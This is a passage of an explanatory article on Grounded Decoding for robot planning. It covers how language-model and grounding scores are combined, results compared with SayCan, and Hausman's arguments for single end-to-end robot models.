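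Suppose the task is to stack some blocks, and the command so far is "pick up the". The language model gives "red" 0.5, "blue" 0.3 and "yellow" 0.2 (again, all the numbers are invented). But there is no red block on the table, and the blue block has another block on top of it. The grounding function gives the three words 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two scores for each word gives 0.025, 0.03 and 0.18, so the next word is "yellow", which the language model had ranked last.

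For this to work, the grounding function has to score incomplete commands. "Pick up" should score high as long as the robot can pick up something, and the score should fall only when the command names an object the robot can't pick up. A controller trained only on complete commands may not do this well, so Huang and colleagues also trained their table-top controller on fragments, such as "pick up the yellow block" without the part about where to put it.

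Greedy search can still choose a word that leaves no good way to finish the command. For example, it may choose the yellow block, which is easy to pick up, when there is nowhere suitable to put it. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial commands and choosing among them later.

### Why multiply the two scores?

The aim is to find the command that is most probable given both the instruction and the scene. Bayes' rule gives

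*p(command | instruction, scene) ∝ p(command | instruction) × p(command | scene) ÷ p(command)*

if the instruction and the scene are independent once we know the command. Huang and colleagues also assume that the instruction and the scene are independent before we know the command, and that all commands are equally likely in advance. The last assumption lets them drop the division.

These assumptions are not realistic. For example, people usually ask for things they can see, so an instruction carries information about the scene. This error is harmless because it changes the result by the same factor for every command. Dropping the division could matter more, because if both models favor common phrases, a phrase's frequency is counted twice. Several of the grounding scores are also not true probabilities, so the derivation is better read as motivation for the method than as proof that it finds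 the best command.

### Where the grounding scores come from

One could instead describe the scene in the prompt, as Code as Policies did by listing the objects on the table. Huang and colleagues argue that this often leaves out what matters, such as whether a visible object is within the robot's reach or whether a door needs a key. They also scored every sensible table-top command in four scenes. Most of the commands were impossible, and the possible ones were not always worded similarly, so language alone would not have been enough to identify them.

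The experiments used four kinds of grounding function:

| Kind | How it produces a score | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | The controller's own scores for where to pick and place, or a learned value function | Table-top and maze |
| Object detector | The detector's highest confidence that the named object is in the image | Kitchen |
| Preference | 0.5 if the command names one of two preferred objects, otherwise 0.1 | Some box packing |
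| Safety | Almost 0 if the command contains "red" or "knife", otherwise 1 | Most box packing |

When several functions apply, the system multiplies their scores. The preference function is deliberately weak, so a better fit on other criteria can outweigh it. The safety function, which uses knives and red boxes to represent hazards, is meant to be strict.

But the safety rule looks for forbidden words and doesn't check movements, so it can't catch hazards that arise from how a task interacts with the objects around it. It penalizes "pick up the knife" but does nothing if the arm knocks a knife off the table while reaching for a cupcake. It would also penalize picking up a red apple and allow "pick up the blade". *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) makes the broader point that, in planners such as SayCan and Code as Policies, a step can be relevant and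 physically feasible but still unsafe because of such hazards.

The rule is also not quite absolute, because Huang and colleagues gave forbidden words a tiny score instead of zero to keep the combined probability above zero. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, object that such guidance is "soft" and can still allow infeasible plans. Their method also multiplies the language model's probability by a second number, but this number estimates the chance that the finished plan will satisfy every constraint. It is exactly zero if no ending can satisfy them all. With the dishwasher closed, for example, the model can't write a step that puts a plate inside until it has written one that opens the door.

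Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated household tasks with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding constraints raised the share of plans that ran to the end from 1% to 100%, and the share that achieved the goal from 0% to 47%. The guarantee covers only the constraints that people have encoded, so a plan can obey all of them and still fail or create a hazard they don't cover.

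### Table-top and maze results

Huang and colleagues first tested Grounded Decoding in two simulations. In one, a robot arm controlled by CLIPort rearranged letters, blocks and bowls, or packed boxes. In the other, an agent moved through a two-dimensional maze with locked doors and keys. The baseline in this table used the same kind of language model and controller without grounding. "New" tasks had no example in the prompt.

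| Task | Language model alone | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box packing | 11% | 79% | 78% |
| Blocks and bowls, familiar | 35% | 60% | 77% |
| Blocks and bowls, new | 28% | 44% | 50% |
| Letters, familiar | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Letters, new | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| Maze, easy | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, medium | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Maze, hard | 54% | 78% | 88% |

The jump in box packing is the largest, but it is not a fair measure of how much grounding helps a planner. The team enforced the safety and preference rules only during the test. The prompt didn't mention them, and two of its examples broke the safety rule, one by putting a knife in the brown box and another by putting snacks in a red box. Without grounding, the language model was copying examples that the scoring counted as wrong. On the three packing tasks with the safety rule, average success rose from 10%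 to 92% with greedy search. On the one without it, success rose from 15% to 40%.

The result shows that a developer can add a rule without retraining the model or rewriting its prompt, but not how well the model would have done if the prompt had told it to avoid knives and red boxes.

The block tasks are better evidence, since they used only affordances. Success at stacking only the blocks with cool colors rose from 20% to 70%. Success at moving the blocks with primary colors to the left rose only from 20% to 30%, a difference of two runs out of 20. Greedy search did worse than no grounding at putting blocks in bowls of a different color (30% against 45%), though beam search reached 55%. These scores also include errors by the arm, so a correct plan could still fail.

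In the maze, grounding helped most when the instruction contained the least information. A language model can follow an easy instruction, such as to open the blue door and then the red one, without information about the layout. With a harder instruction, such as "traverse the rooms to get to the goal", the model has to work out which door to open and where to find the key, and the value function supplies information about what is possible from the agent's current position. SayCan similarly gained nothing from its value function when people spelled out every step. The maze results come from 100 randomly generated starts, compared with 20 runs for each table-top task.

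### The real kitchen

The only test on a real robot used Grounded Decoding for a much smaller job. Huang and colleagues added an object detector, OWL-ViT, to SayCan's kitchen robot. The detector had not been trained on robot data, and they found that it worked best when they limited its influence.

Before planning, a language model wrote a sentence of reasoning, such as "I will find the [pepsi] and the [apple]" for the request "I want a soda that is not coke, and a fruit". Grounding switched on when the model wrote an opening bracket and off when it wrote a closing one, so the detector affected only the object names. SayCan's scoring then chose the actions from its usual list.

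| Requests | Planning, SayCan | Planning, with grounded reasoning | Execution, SayCan | Execution, with grounded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object named | 85% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| Object not named | 33% | 58% | 25% | 44% |

The improvement occurs only on ambiguous requests such as "bring me a fruit", where the robot first has to determine which fruit is available. We would expect this if the detector helps by identifying the object, because it has nothing to add when the request already names the object. The appendix lists only ten ambiguous requests and seven clear ones, and the team assumed that all the necessary objects were in view.

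The kitchen experiment supports grounding a word in an image, but it did not test Grounded Decoding as a replacement for SayCan's list. The evidence for using Grounded Decoding to write whole commands comes from simulation.

### Cheaper than SayCan, but not more successful

If any of 50 objects can go on any other, SayCan must score 50 × 49 = 2,450 commands at every step. The command about the yellow block has 12 words. If each word is one token, scoring 2,450 commands of that length means processing about 29,400 tokens to choose one step. Grounded Decoding with greedy search generates 12 tokens. Adding objects to the table doesn't increase the language model's computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it generates one.

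Huang and colleagues compared the methods directly:

| | Greedy search | Beam search | SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| Relative number of tokens | 1 | 4.3 | 113.7 |

SayCan had the highest success rate. Huang and colleagues describe their method as two orders of magnitude more efficient with comparable performance, but the hundredfold saving came from greedy search, whose success rate was 14 percentage points lower than SayCan's. Beam search is the more attractive compromise, as it used about a twenty-sixth of SayCan's tokens and its success rate was only four points lower. The token count also excludes the computation needed to run the grounding functions, which score candidate words at each step.

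The other gain is an open vocabulary, which lets the model write commands that are not on a predefined list. The controller still has to be able to carry them out. CLIPort could accept many combinations of objects and places, but it could not open a drawer, even if the language model wrote that command.

### The case for one model

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general grounding function and had to find or build a different one for each setting. They hoped that larger robot models would eventually remove this bottleneck. The language model also often needed careful prompting to use verbs the robot could act on and to name objects that were likely to be there. They suggest that combining two models' scores may be more limiting than using a single model for both language and grounding. In their method, information about the scene can change which word is chosen, but the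 language model doesn't use it to compute its probabilities.

In 2022, before the Grounded Decoding paper came out, Hausman told TalkRL that robot learning tends to start with separate modules because they are easier to build and understand. Once these modules work, researchers combine them and train the whole system for the result they want. He said this had happened with perception and control, and he thought language planners and robot controllers were at the start of the same cycle. Prompting a language model had been the "path of least resistance" for SayCan, he said, but a later system might train the planner and the skills together on the robot's own data.

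Still, he expected some form of language models' general knowledge to remain useful, perhaps in models that also take in images and other kinds of input.

By 2025 Hausman was running Physical Intelligence and had become more definite. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with him and his colleague Tobi Springenberg, he said that dividing the problem into perception, planning and control had been a mistake. In such a pipeline, one part might pass an object's position to the next, which plans a path for a third to follow. He said these fixed interfaces were "the pieces that broke down". Grounded Decoding also has such an interface, because the controller receives only a short written command, such as "pick up the glass", which doesn't specify how tightly to hold it.

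Training one network to turn camera images into movements avoids the interfaces, but Hausman said it took a lot of data and often failed when a task required common sense. Vision-language-action models address this by starting from a model that has already learned from internet text and images. Like SayCan's language model, they are meant to give the robot knowledge that would be impractical to collect through its own experience.

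When an interviewer asked whether the field might return to breaking big problems into smaller ones, Hausman replied, "I don't see us going back." He also rejected the compromise of building in rules that people already know, such as Newtonian physics, because he thinks this limits what a model can learn.

Some researchers still use the modular approach. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) keeps planning separate from motor control and adds a rule-based check before planning starts. If the robot can't reliably match an instruction to objects in the home, the check can make it ask for clarification or refuse. The check needs no training, and researchers can measure its effect separately from the planner's. Grounded Decoding has a similar advantage. As with SayCan, a developer can trace a bad choice to one of the two scores, which a single network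 does not automatically allow.

Physical Intelligence's models use some of SayCan's ideas in a different form. Springenberg told Sequoia Capital that a model asked to clean a kitchen writes its own subtasks in language, such as moving a glass to the sink. The company also trains a value function to predict the chance of success, but uses it to help determine which parts of the robot's past attempts the model should learn to repeat, rather than to choose the next skill as SayCan did. In one case, 30 to 40 steps before a robot inserted a coffee machine's filter holder at the wrong angle, the predicted chance of success dropped.

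With this kind of training, the company's π*0.6 model made coffee, folded laundry and assembled boxes at more than twice the rate of a model trained only on human demonstrations. One robot served coffee for 13 hours. The comparison is good evidence for learning from experience, but it does not show that a single model beats a modular system.

Hausman also expects robot models to reason in more than words, and told Sequoia Capital that they might use a mix of text, images and possible paths of movement. Grounded Decoding, by contrast, has to express every plan as a written command.

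In 2026 Hausman was still arguing for generality. The Generalist summarizes the thesis of its interview with him as a bet that scaling could do for robots what it did for language models, provided Physical Intelligence resists commercial pressure to specialize. In the 2025 interview, he had said it was too early to decide whether to sell models, robots or complete systems. In October 2026 the company began offering its models to outside developers through a test service, which it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Developers upload data from their robots, use it to fine-tune a model on the company's computers, and then use that model to run the robots.
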